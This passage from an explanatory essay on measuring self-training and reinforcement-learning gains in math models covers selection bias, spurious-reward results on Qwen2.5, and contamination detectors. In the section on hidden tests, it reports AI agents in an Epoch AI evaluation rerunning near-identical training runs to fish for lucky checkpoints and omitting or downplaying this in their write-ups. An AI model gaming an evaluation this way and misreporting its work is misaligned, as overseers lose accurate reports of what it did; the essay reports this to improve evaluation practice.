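| | MathQA | 62.5 | 24.9 | 57.3 |
| | MMLU (science and mathematics) | 53.6 | 40.1 | 52.6 |
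| Llama 2 7B | SVAMP | 39.6 | 30.1 | 38.0 |
| | ASDiv | 51.9 | 42.9 | 51.2 |

Seven of the ten scores fell after one round. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to memorization of the training data. As evidence, they report that training changed the middle layers of the network most, while the early and late layers mattered most for mathematics. This evidence is only correlational. The middle layers also changed most when they trained on a limited set of human-written solutions, so the pattern is not specific to self-generated text.

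Some of the score swings look too large to be changes in reasoning. On SVAMP and ASDiv, two sets of simple arithmetic word problems, the smallest model's scores jumped from under 10% to 36% and 51%, then collapsed again after merging. It seems likely that the original model often failed to give its answers in the format the grader expected, and that self-training taught it the format. The opposite may have happened on MathQA, a multiple-choice test with five options, where the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 62.5% to 24.9%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. A model trained to write out numbers may stop choosing among lettered options. Developers can check for such formatting failures by counting the answers that the grader could not parse.

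Singh and colleagues found little damage of this kind. Training PaLM 2-L on MATH improved its score on GSM8K. They also tested several checkpoints on the 23 varied reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard and found no major decline on any task. This may be partly because they restarted from the original model each round. When they continued from the latest model instead, the APPS score was similar but the HumanEval score was substantially worse. But restarting cannot explain the whole difference, because the one-round results in the table also began from the original models. The results may also differ because PaLM 2-L was larger than the two Qwen models and, unlike them, had not had instruction training. No experiment has separated these possibilities, so a developer cannot assume that a loop that was harmless for one model will be harmless for another.

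### Newly written problems

All of these tests use published problems that a model may have seen before self-training began. Newly written problems reduce that risk. Singh and colleagues tested the self-trained PaLM 2-L on the 2023 Hungarian high school final exam in mathematics, written in the same year as the experiment. They graded its answers by hand with the official marking scheme, and it scored higher than every other model in the comparison except GPT-4. Several models specialized in mathematics did well on GSM8K but poorly on this exam, which suggests that their GSM8K scores overstated their general ability.

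The exam is weaker evidence about the effect of self-training. The trained model was compared with other models, not with PaLM 2-L before self-training, and the other models' scores came from an earlier evaluation with a different grader. To learn whether a loop helped, a developer needs to give the new exam to the model before and after the loop, preferably with someone grading both sets of answers without knowing which is which.

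New problems also need to match the old ones in difficulty. Otherwise a lower score could mean either that the old problems had leaked or that the new ones are harder. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution* describes SOOHAK, a set of 439 problems that 64 mathematicians wrote from scratch without AI help. The leading models in the original tests scored fairly close together on an easier companion set. On the research-level problems, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 30%, while the models with openly available parameters stayed below 15%. The benchmark's developers suggest that the open models transfer less well to unpublished material because their training covered fewer specialized fields. But since the gap appeared only at the harder level, difficulty may matter as much as novelty. (For arithmetic, a program can generate new problems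 at any chosen difficulty.)

A new problem is no longer new to models once someone publishes it and developers collect the page as training data. Sherburn (2026) withholds the eight AI research tasks in the *TasteVal* benchmark for this reason, but this means outsiders cannot check whether the tasks are fair or contain errors.

### The best of several scores

A clean test can still mislead when developers use it to choose which model to report. If a model has true accuracy $p$ and the test has $n$ questions, chance gives the measured score a standard error of

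$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a checkpoint's true accuracy is 50%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 9.1 percentage points with 30 questions and 2.2 with 500. The largest of ten independent, normally distributed errors is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero. The best of ten equal checkpoints therefore averaged about 64% in the earlier 30-question example, and it would average 53.4% on 500 questions. With 100 checkpoints, the largest error is on average 2.51 standard errors above zero.

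| Average overstatement, in points | 30 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 0 | 0 |
| Best of 10 | 14 | 3.4 |
| Best of 100 | 23 | 5.6 |

Choosing among a hundred checkpoints instead of ten increases the overstatement by only about 60%, while using a test of 30 questions instead of 500 quadruples it, so small tests are the more serious danger.

Real inflation is usually smaller than the table shows because checkpoints from one run tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. A test that happens to be easy raises all their scores without giving any of them an advantage. If the errors of every pair of checkpoints have correlation $\rho$, selection inflates the score by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times the figure in the table. At a correlation of 0.75, the inflation for ten checkpoints is halved, to about 7 points on 30 questions and 1.7 on 500. Inflation also shrinks when the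 checkpoints differ in ability. If one is ten points better than the rest on a 500-question test, it will nearly always score highest because it is better, so selection will inflate its score very little.

Choosing the best round by test score matters more when the claimed gain is small. Wu and colleagues report each method's best round, judged on the test problems themselves, much as Zelikman and colleagues reported STaR's best results. On MBPP, a set of Python exercises with 500 test problems, Mistral-7B started at 35.2%, and its best scores were 35.8%, 37.0% and 36.4%. These gains are smaller than one standard error. If a method had no effect over five rounds and the errors were independent, choosing the best round would still add about 2.5 points. Selection cannot plausibly account for the same model's gains of 7 to 11 points on GSM8K.

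In the same paper, Wu and colleagues propose choosing the training method by how often the model's sampled answers are correct after the first fine-tuning. They suggest DPO or the mixture above 50% and fine-tuning alone below that. They measured how often answers were correct on the test problems, so a developer who copied them would be using the test set to pick the method. The rule also failed in one of their own experiments. Mistral-7B sampled correct answers to MATH problems only 14% of the time, yet the mixed method scored 17.6% against 15.4% for fine-tuning alone.

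Developers can avoid this upward bias by choosing a checkpoint on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. Suppose a developer picks the best of the ten equal checkpoints on 500 validation questions, then tests only that checkpoint on 500 untouched questions. Luck on the first set doesn't affect the score on the second, so the reported score will average 50%, the checkpoint's true accuracy. It will still vary by about 2.2 points in either direction.

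The second set gives this protection only as long as the developer doesn't use it to make any choices. If the developer dislikes the result, changes the filter and tests again, the second set has become another validation set. The same happens if the developer uses the test curve to decide how many rounds to run. On APPS, for example, anyone who used the test scores to decide to stop after the first round would need new problems to measure the chosen model fairly.

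### Hidden tests and repeated runs in current evaluations

AI agents can now run training experiments, and they can make the same mistakes in choosing and reporting results. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a benchmark from the company Scale that separates the two. It has 45 tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data. Each agent starts from a working baseline with a fixed budget of time and computing power. It can run a validation script any number of times, but Scale copies only the final submission into a clean environment and scores it on a hidden test.

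The score is how much of the gap between the baseline and the best possible result the agent closes. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent reaches 74%, it has closed 63 of the 89 points, or 71%. Scale gives each model three attempts per task and reports the mean. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7%. Reporting the best of three instead would raise the result by about 0.85 standard deviations on average, even with no change in ability.

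Before admitting a task, Scale also reruns the baseline to see how much its hidden-test score varies, which gives Yi and Gosai an estimate of how large a gain could be noise. Scale also has agents try to cheat the grader before the task is admitted, so that it can fix any weakness they find. A hidden test can still become less reliable if developers repeatedly submit versions of a model and publicize the one with the highest score, though this happens much more slowly than when an agent can query the test directly.

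*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that agents exploited random variation in an evaluation run by Epoch AI, a research institute. Epoch gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a training method. The target was the improvement from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a published technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO.

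Both agents struggled and began repeating almost identical training runs, which would eventually make an ineffective method look useful by luck. The transcripts show that both recognized this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measures, while Sol's write-up omitted them. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion, but say evaluators should exclude the resulting gains.

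Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that was within the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

An untouched test would not have fully solved this problem, because training runs also vary by chance. Singh and colleagues met the same difficulty when a run with 4,000 MATH questions scored slightly below one with 2,000. They suspected random variation in fine-tuning but lacked the resources for the repeated runs needed to measure it. If a method is run ten times, the luckiest run may produce a model that really is slightly better, and an untouched test would confirm that. But it would be wrong to credit the method, because ten runs of the baseline would have had the same chance of a lucky result.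 A fair comparison gives the baseline as many runs as the new method, compares the averages, and records every run, including those left out of the write-up.

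## Qwen2.5: score gains from random rewards

Developers usually credit a model's improvement after training to the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Spurious Rewards*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and randomly gave each attempt a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 29.1 points.

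The result matters for other studies because researchers had usually tested new training methods on Qwen models. If random rewards can add 21 points to a Qwen model's score, a similar gain from a new reward is little evidence that the reward works. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some attribute the gain to test questions that leaked into Qwen's original training data, and others think training strengthens useful behaviors the model already has, almost regardless of the reward.

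### One model, five rewards

Shao and colleagues changed the reward rule while keeping the model, training settings and source of the problems fixed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4%.

| Attempts that earn a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those matching the model's most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| Those matching a common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
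| A random half | 21.4 |
| Those with any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The last three rewards are spurious, meaning they carry little or no information about correctness, or even favor wrong answers. Shao and colleagues suspect that rewarding wrong answers helps partly because many of them are close to correct, so training still reinforces reasoning that is mostly sound.

Llama models from Meta and OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI mostly showed little change or got worse when trained with spurious rewards. The OLMo models improved substantially only when trained with correct answers.

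Qwen2.5-Math-7B eventually gained 15 to 20 points even when the random reward was extremely rare. With a 0.1% chance of a reward per attempt, only about 1.6% of the groups of 16 attempts per problem contain any reward, and the rest give GRPO no training signal.

When rewards are random, correct attempts are as common among the rewarded attempts as among the unrewarded ones. GRPO reinforces the rewarded attempts and penalizes the others, so the effects on correct answers cancel on average. Even if many rewarded attempts are correct, some other part of the training must account for any systematic gain.

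### How clipping could strengthen a habit

Shao and colleagues' candidate is clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one batch of attempts can move the model. The developer samples a batch from the current model and then makes several updates with it (eight in this experiment). For each token, let $\rho$ be its probability under the partly updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. If the attempt has advantage $A$, the token contributes

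$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

to the quantity that training maximizes. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit, and $\epsilon$ was 0.2. So if an attempt earned a reward, the update stops pushing its tokens up once they are 20% more probable than before. If it earned none, the update stops pushing them down once they are 20% less probable.

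With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes on a token cancel on average as long as $\rho$ stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, clipping removes the upward pushes and leaves the downward ones. Below 0.8, it does the reverse. The average push is

$$\mu\,\nabla_\theta\rho \times \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \rho < 1-\epsilon \\ \;\;\,0 & \text{if } 1-\epsilon \le \rho \le 1+\epsilon \\ -1 & \text{if } \rho > 1+\epsilon \end{cases}$$

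where $\mu$ is the chance of a positive advantage multiplied by its average size.

Clipping therefore pulls a token back towards its old probability, but it can only push a token up if the old probability was above about 0.83, because the upper limit is then greater than 1. A token with a probability of 0.85, for example, has an upper limit of 1.02, so clipping never pushes it down but does push it up if it falls below 0.68. Clipping pushes a token with a probability of 0.02 back in either direction once it leaves the range from 0.016 to 0.024. Shao and colleagues argue that, over hundreds of steps, the model concentrates on whatever it already tended to write.

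That helps only if the model's existing habits are good. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B they found a habit they call code reasoning. The model writes a Python program mid-solution and then writes the program's output itself, because it can't run code. When asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, gave the output as 10.816653826391969 (correct to 14 decimal places), and answered $3\sqrt{13}$.

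Before training, 65% of the model's MATH-500 answers contained code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. (The paper also gives the second accuracy as 35%, but only 28% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) With random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose as high as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this change would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half the gain. This estimate is crude because the model may have used code more often on easier problems.

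Experiments that directly changed the habit of writing code also support the view that it explains part of the gains. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, while the same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from answers that contained code, the format reward, which is normally given for any boxed answer, stopped helping. But the reward for wrong answers worked as well as before on MATH-500, so code can't be the only useful habit. A reward for avoiding repetitive text also improved the Qwen mathematics models.

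The evidence that clipping causes the gains is weaker. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards produced no meaningful gain on average across several seeds. But results varied widely among the runs with clipping switched off, and some reached high accuracy. Results were steadier in the runs that avoided clipping by making one update per batch, but those runs made only an eighth as many updates.

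Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with closely matched settings and got nearly the opposite result. Their unclipped runs often improved and their clipped runs sometimes declined. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also calculate that the ordinary learning signal was at least 17 times larger than clipping's correction to it. I give that calculation less weight than the runs, since the ordinary signal averages out to zero under random rewards and clipping's small correction does not. But the conflicting runs still leave it in doubt whether clipping explains the gains. Shao and colleagues originally left the exact mechanism to future work, but they give clipping as the explanation in the abstract of their February 2026 revision.

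### Memorized test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5 had already seen many of the test questions. Their partial-prompt test gives a model the first part of a question and lets it continue. They then check whether the model reproduces the missing words exactly and whether it answers the full question correctly, even though the prompt may have left out most of it.

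For example, when given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n^{th}$ power?", which is the rest of the MATH-500 question, and correctly answered 7. Llama3.1-8B generated a different question. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model completed word for word when given the first 60% of the text.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
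|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC (competition problems) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Given the same partial questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 and 2.0% of LiveMathBench, while Llama answered 2.4% and 1.0%. Even when given only 40% of each MATH-500 question, the Qwen model reproduced the rest exactly for 39.2% of questions.

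These figures are hard to explain without contamination. The newer tests serve as a control, because a model that was just good at guessing how questions end should complete some of those too. The control matters more when less of the question is hidden, since the ending is then easier to guess. With 80% of each question visible, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of the AIME 2025 questions and Llama completed 10%, although neither could have trained on them.

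Like a search for shared wording, the test can miss a leaked paraphrase or answer sheet, so a low score does not prove that a benchmark is uncontaminated. A high score shows that the model was exposed to the question, but the model might still solve it rather than recall the answer. Exposure alone also does not show that leaked answers caused the gain from random rewards.

To test the cause, Wu, Zhang and colleagues built RandomCalculation, a program that generates new arithmetic problems. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions of 1 to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and validated it on another 300, then did the same with ten-step problems.

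The answers often have many decimals, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never pay out. For a model's answer $a$ and the true answer $b$, the correct reward was instead

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is here a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 8,586, an answer that is off by 0.5 earns about 0.75, and one that is off by 100 earns about 0.49.

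With this reward, the model improved steadily and outperformed the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these faded on ten-step problems. Rewarding the opposite of correctness quickly ruined performance. Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination rather than mathematical ability explains the gains on MATH-500.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. RandomCalculation problems are new to the model, but they are also unlike MATH-500 problems, and Qwen gets worse at them as the number of steps grows. Random rewards might fail there because the model has no strong, useful habit for them to amplify. Separating the two explanations requires problems that haven't leaked but that the model already solves well.

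### Gains without leaked questions

Wu, Wang and colleagues (*Mirage or Method?*, 2025) looked for such problems in KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B could complete any of its Operation questions, even when shown 80% of the question. But when the researchers measured familiarity by allowing several attempts at each question, both models often solved them. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy before training and after training with three of the rewards.

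| Test | Before | Random | Format | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (leaked, familiar) | 40.8 | 57.5 | 55.3 | 71.0 |
| KOR Operation (familiar) | 27.2 | 53.6 | 37.2 | 82.4 |
| KOR Counterfactual (familiar) | 17.2 | 30.8 | 21.6 | 79.6 |
| KOR Logic (unfamiliar) | 8.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 46.4 |
| KOR Cipher (unfamiliar) | 4.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 20.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (unfamiliar) | 45.2 | 32.7 | 44.4 | 62.7 |

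The 26-point gain on Operation is good evidence that random rewards can raise scores without leaked questions. It is much larger than the gain from the format reward, so learning to present answers properly probably doesn't explain all of it. Llama's result is less convincing. The model gained 8.8 points on Operation from random rewards and 8.4 from the format reward, so it may have learned little more than the format. On MATH-500, the format reward also raised Qwen2.5-7B's score nearly as much as the random reward did.

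Chen and colleagues also argue that contamination cannot fully explain the gains. Random rewards improved a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated, did not make similar gains. But they note that both the base model and the teacher of this Llama model show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so the Llama model's gain on that benchmark does not rule out memorization. Shao and colleagues did see gains in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, though these took longer to appear.

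Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models benefit more because random rewards do them less damage. If $n_c$ of $G$ attempts are correct, they put the expected loss of useful signal at

$$\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}.$$

With 16 attempts, the formula gives 4 when half are correct and about 0.9 when 15 are. But it also gives the total signal that a correct reward would have provided, so random rewards on average destroy all of that signal at every level of accuracy. A strong model loses less only because a correct reward would have given it less signal. The formula may help explain why the scores of stronger models fluctuate less, but not why they rise.

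The leakage and habit explanations conflict less than their proponents suggest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues also use the clipping argument, proposing that clipping strengthens leaked answers because they already have high probability, just as it would strengthen code reasoning. The habit of reasoning in code may even come from the leak. When Qwen completed partial questions, some of its solutions contained valid Python, which suggests that it had trained on web pages with benchmark questions and worked solutions. Memorized answers cannot explain everything, though, since Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered correctly when the numbers in benchmark questions changed, but stopped writing code when the story around the numbers changed.

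Analysis of the model's internals has not settled what causes the gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces them to particular layers and interprets them as memory retrieval. But it counts every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which would include questions the model solved because it had switched to code. *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) considers the cause an open question because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

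### A starting score that was too low

Part of the 21.4-point gain may come from an unfavorable starting prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% with its default prompt and 63.2% with one from another research project. With "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text in front of each question, it scored 68.8%. This 19.4-point gain required no training and left the model about 2 points below its score after training with random rewards.

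Formatting accounts for some of this. With the default prompt, the grader could read only 78.9% of the answers. If the unreadable answers had been right as often as the readable ones, the score would have been about 62.6%. That is a rise of 13.2 points, close to the 13.8-point gain from the format reward. But readability doesn't explain the differences between prompts, since the placeholder text gave the highest accuracy with only 84.1% of answers readable.

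Wu, Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with the chat template, the standard wrapper that marks a question as a user's message. The template sharply lowered the Qwen models' scores before training, and much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only restored the score it had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claim of improved reasoning should at least beat what ordinary prompting achieves. Developers can apply this standard with little effort by trying several prompts on the original model, choosing the best on validation questions, and using its score as the baseline.

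### Three controls and their limits

A random-reward run repeats the training with the same model, problems, prompt and number of updates, but assigns rewards by coin flip. On MATH-500, the correct reward beat this control by 7.7 points, which is a better estimate of the answer key's contribution than the full 29.1-point gain. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and results can vary between random-reward runs, so developers should repeat both kinds of run with several seeds. For a loop like STaR, an equivalent control would fine-tune the model on the same number of its own attempts, chosen without checking the answers.

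The control does not explain why the random run improved. The 7.7 points could also understate what the model learned from correct answers, because the two runs may have improved in different ways. With correct rewards, code reasoning first became more common, then declined as the model got better at solving problems in words. A more serious limit is that subtracting the control's gain would not remove the effect of a learned shortcut, because a model learns to fool the verifier only in the run where the verifier gives the rewards.

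Training a second model family tests whether a method depends on one model's peculiarities. Shao and colleagues applied two published methods, one that rewards majority answers and one that trains on a single problem, to ten models. Both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on the others. Llama may fail because it lacks an ability the method relies on, so its failure does not show that the Qwen result came from contamination. Contamination also remains possible when a method works on both models, since both may have been trained on the same web pages. A second model with published training data, such as OLMo, lets researchers search that data for the test questions.

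Testing on problems written after the training data was fixed is the most direct protection against leaked questions. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's release, correct rewards still had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Each year's set has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points and the smaller changes could easily be noise.

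New problems need to match the old ones in type as well as difficulty. A gain can disappear because the new problems require methods the model rarely uses, so developers should include some types of problem the model already handles well, as in the KOR-Bench experiment. Generated problems such as RandomCalculation provide enough fresh questions, but improvement on long calculations does not necessarily carry over to geometry.

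## Leaked and rephrased test questions: what contamination detectors miss

Wu, Zhang and colleagues could show that Qwen2.5 had trained on MATH-500 because the model finished many of the questions word for word. A model may not do that if it trained on reworded questions, or if its developers trained it much further after it saw them. Researchers have therefore built detectors that look for fainter traces, mostly in the probabilities a model assigns to text. These detectors are hard to evaluate on a commercial model because nobody outside the company knows which questions leaked. Researchers can instead train their own model on some test questions deliberately and check whether the detectors find them.

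### Ten detectors and a known leak

In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of leaked questions on six mathematics and science benchmarks, including AIME and GPQA. They randomly split each benchmark in half and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary reasoning problems plus one half of each benchmark, with solutions written by a stronger model. The leak raised the model's average accuracy by 8.8 points, from 38.4% when trained without the leaked half to 47.2% with it.

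Next, they ran ten published detectors, each of which gives a question a higher score the more it looks like training data. They measured success by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen leaked question scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{leaked}} > s_{\text{unseen}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{leaked}} = s_{\text{unseen}}).$$

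Suppose three leaked questions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three unseen ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The leaked question scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 89%. Guessing would give 50%.

One of the simplest detectors uses the loss, the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each token of a text $y$ following a question $x$:

$$L(x,y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

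The loss is 0.11 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if it gives every token a probability of 0.5. An unusually low loss suggests that the model was trained on the material. Outsiders rarely have the solutions a model was trained on, so Wang and colleagues had the model generate eight solutions to each question and averaged the detector's score over them.

A low loss can also mean that a question is easy. A detector called LiRA accounts for this by comparing the model's probabilities with those of a reference model, which ideally had similar training without the leaked questions. LiRA performed best of the ten detectors, but outsiders will rarely have a suitable reference model.

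The table tracks the contaminated model through a short run of reinforcement learning with GRPO. The inflation column compares the contaminated model with one that went through the same stages on clean data only.

| Stage of training | Score inflation, in points | LiRA, AUROC in % | Loss, AUROC in % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with leaked questions | 8.8 | 89.1 | 75.5 |
| Then GRPO on clean problems | 5.0 | 80.1 | 61.3 |
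| Then GRPO on clean and leaked problems | 4.4 | 74.9 | 58.8 |

Five of the ten detectors did little better than guessing even before the reinforcement learning, with AUROCs between 50% and 56%. The single-benchmark results are too noisy to conclude much from. For an AIME set, each AUROC compares only 15 questions with 15 others, so its standard error is about 11 points.

A detector with an AUROC of 89% can also miss many leaked questions. Suppose a detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for leaked and unseen questions, and an auditor sets the threshold so that 5% of unseen questions raise a false alarm. LiRA would then catch about 54% of the leaked questions before GRPO and 33% after it, while the loss detector's share would fall from 25% to 11%. An auditor could still detect that a benchmark as a whole had leaked by averaging over many questions, but that requires a matching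 set of questions known to be clean, which the random split provided in this experiment.

The model's score remained inflated, so it had not simply forgotten the leaked material. Extra fine-tuning on clean data did not weaken the detectors. Wang and colleagues trace the drop in detector performance to GRPO's clipping. When they switched clipping off, the loss detector's AUROC stayed at 73%. In their derivation, clipped updates raise the probability of correct solutions more for unseen questions than for leaked ones, which makes the two groups more alike. The derivation assumes that the model trains on the benchmark itself, but the drop also appeared when it trained on clean problems, so the clipping experiments are better evidence that clipping is the cause.

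After 156 steps of this kind of reinforcement learning, the loss detector and two similar ones were near 50%. Many developers of reasoning models use the same kind of training for ordinary reasons, often for many more steps. A clean result from such a detector on a finished reasoning model is therefore little evidence that the model wasn't trained on the test questions.

The experiment is also mildly reassuring about self-training loops. When the leaked half appeared only in the GRPO stage, where the model wrote its own solutions and was rewarded for those that matched an answer key, average accuracy was 39.7%, compared with 40.5% for clean training throughout. However, a Llama model gained about two points from the same leak. At least in short runs, leaked questions seem to do more harm when they come with worked solutions.

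In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four finished reasoning models only on leaked halves, with worked solutions. Average scores rose by between 2.7 and 11.8 points, yet LiRA's AUROC averaged only about 60%, and most of the other detectors performed close to chance. The models' confidence had risen by about the same amount on both halves. Training on the leaked questions had carried over to the unseen ones, and a detector that compares the two groups cannot pick up a change they share.

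### Rewording and the detectors

Rewording a question weakens the detectors further. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected older competition questions that four models could complete word for word and treated them as leaked. A detector based on perplexity, which is the loss in another form, flagged 88% of these questions for Qwen2.5-7B but only 29% after GPT-4o-mini had reworded them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure fell from 94% to 36%. The usual problem is the reverse, in which the model trains on the reworded version and is tested on the original, but the mismatch between training and test wording is the same.

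He and colleagues propose a detector that uses the model's internal layers. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer one can read off which digit the model rates most likely as the answer. On leaked questions, the top-rated digit tends to emerge in earlier layers. A small classifier trained on these patterns flagged 63% of Qwen2.5-7B's reworded questions and wrongly flagged 2% of clean ones.

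However, the clean questions came from different, newer benchmarks, so the classifier may have partly learned to tell benchmarks apart. A stricter check was to train a model repeatedly on chosen questions and apply the same classifier. It flagged at most 45% of them, and by that point the model could complete 79% exactly. The older completion test therefore detected more of the questions known to be in the training data than the classifier meant to replace it did.

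### The same problem in other words

Anyone with access to the training data can search it for reworded test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, for "semantic duplicates". These are training items that are worded differently from a test question but would teach a model all it needs to solve it. For example, one exercise in MBPP asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function that does exactly this with a different name and different code.

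The search covered all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the earlier web-scale text, about 260 gigabytes in total. An embedding model turned each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. For each test question, the researchers took up to 100 candidates from the closest 0.1% of each dataset. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to check whether each candidate was a duplicate of the question, then used the larger Gemini 3 Pro to recheck the ones marked as duplicates.

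Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, and so did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The best standard decontamination method caught only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates.

The CodeForces figure is less reliable than the MBPP one. In a hand check of 190 pairs, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. With 100 candidates per problem, even a 1% error rate would give 63% of problems at least one false duplicate, so the figure's reliability depends heavily on how many errors the second judge removed. Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, because they searched only a sample and the judge also missed some real duplicates. The 28% of CodeForces problems whose single closest match was a duplicate is a more reliable figure. For MBPP, about 40% of the close matches were duplicates, far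 too many to be judging errors. But MBPP consists of basic exercises, such as flattening a list, that any large collection of code will contain.

The researchers measured the effect on scores by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and testing it on both halves. Besides MBPP, they used MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles written as stories, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions. The last column gives the score on a related benchmark before and after fine-tuning.

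| Training on half of the benchmark | Before | Duplicated half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR, heavily rewritten | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3 → 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
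| MBPP, rewritten | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

On MuSR, training on rewritten puzzles raised scores as much as training on exact copies did, and the half of the benchmark without duplicates gained as much as the half with them. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that the model improves on the whole benchmark but not on related ones. Their evidence that related benchmarks don't improve is weak. The one they paired with MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored near chance throughout, and the one they paired with ZebraLogic consists of science questions. On MBPP, where the pairing was closest, training on the rewritten exercises raised the score on the related benchmark by nearly 12 points.

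They also tested a more realistic level of contamination. From the MBPP search, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate a given test problem. They then mixed four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR puzzles into 10,000 ordinary examples. After ten passes over the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 puzzles than models trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the model trained without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

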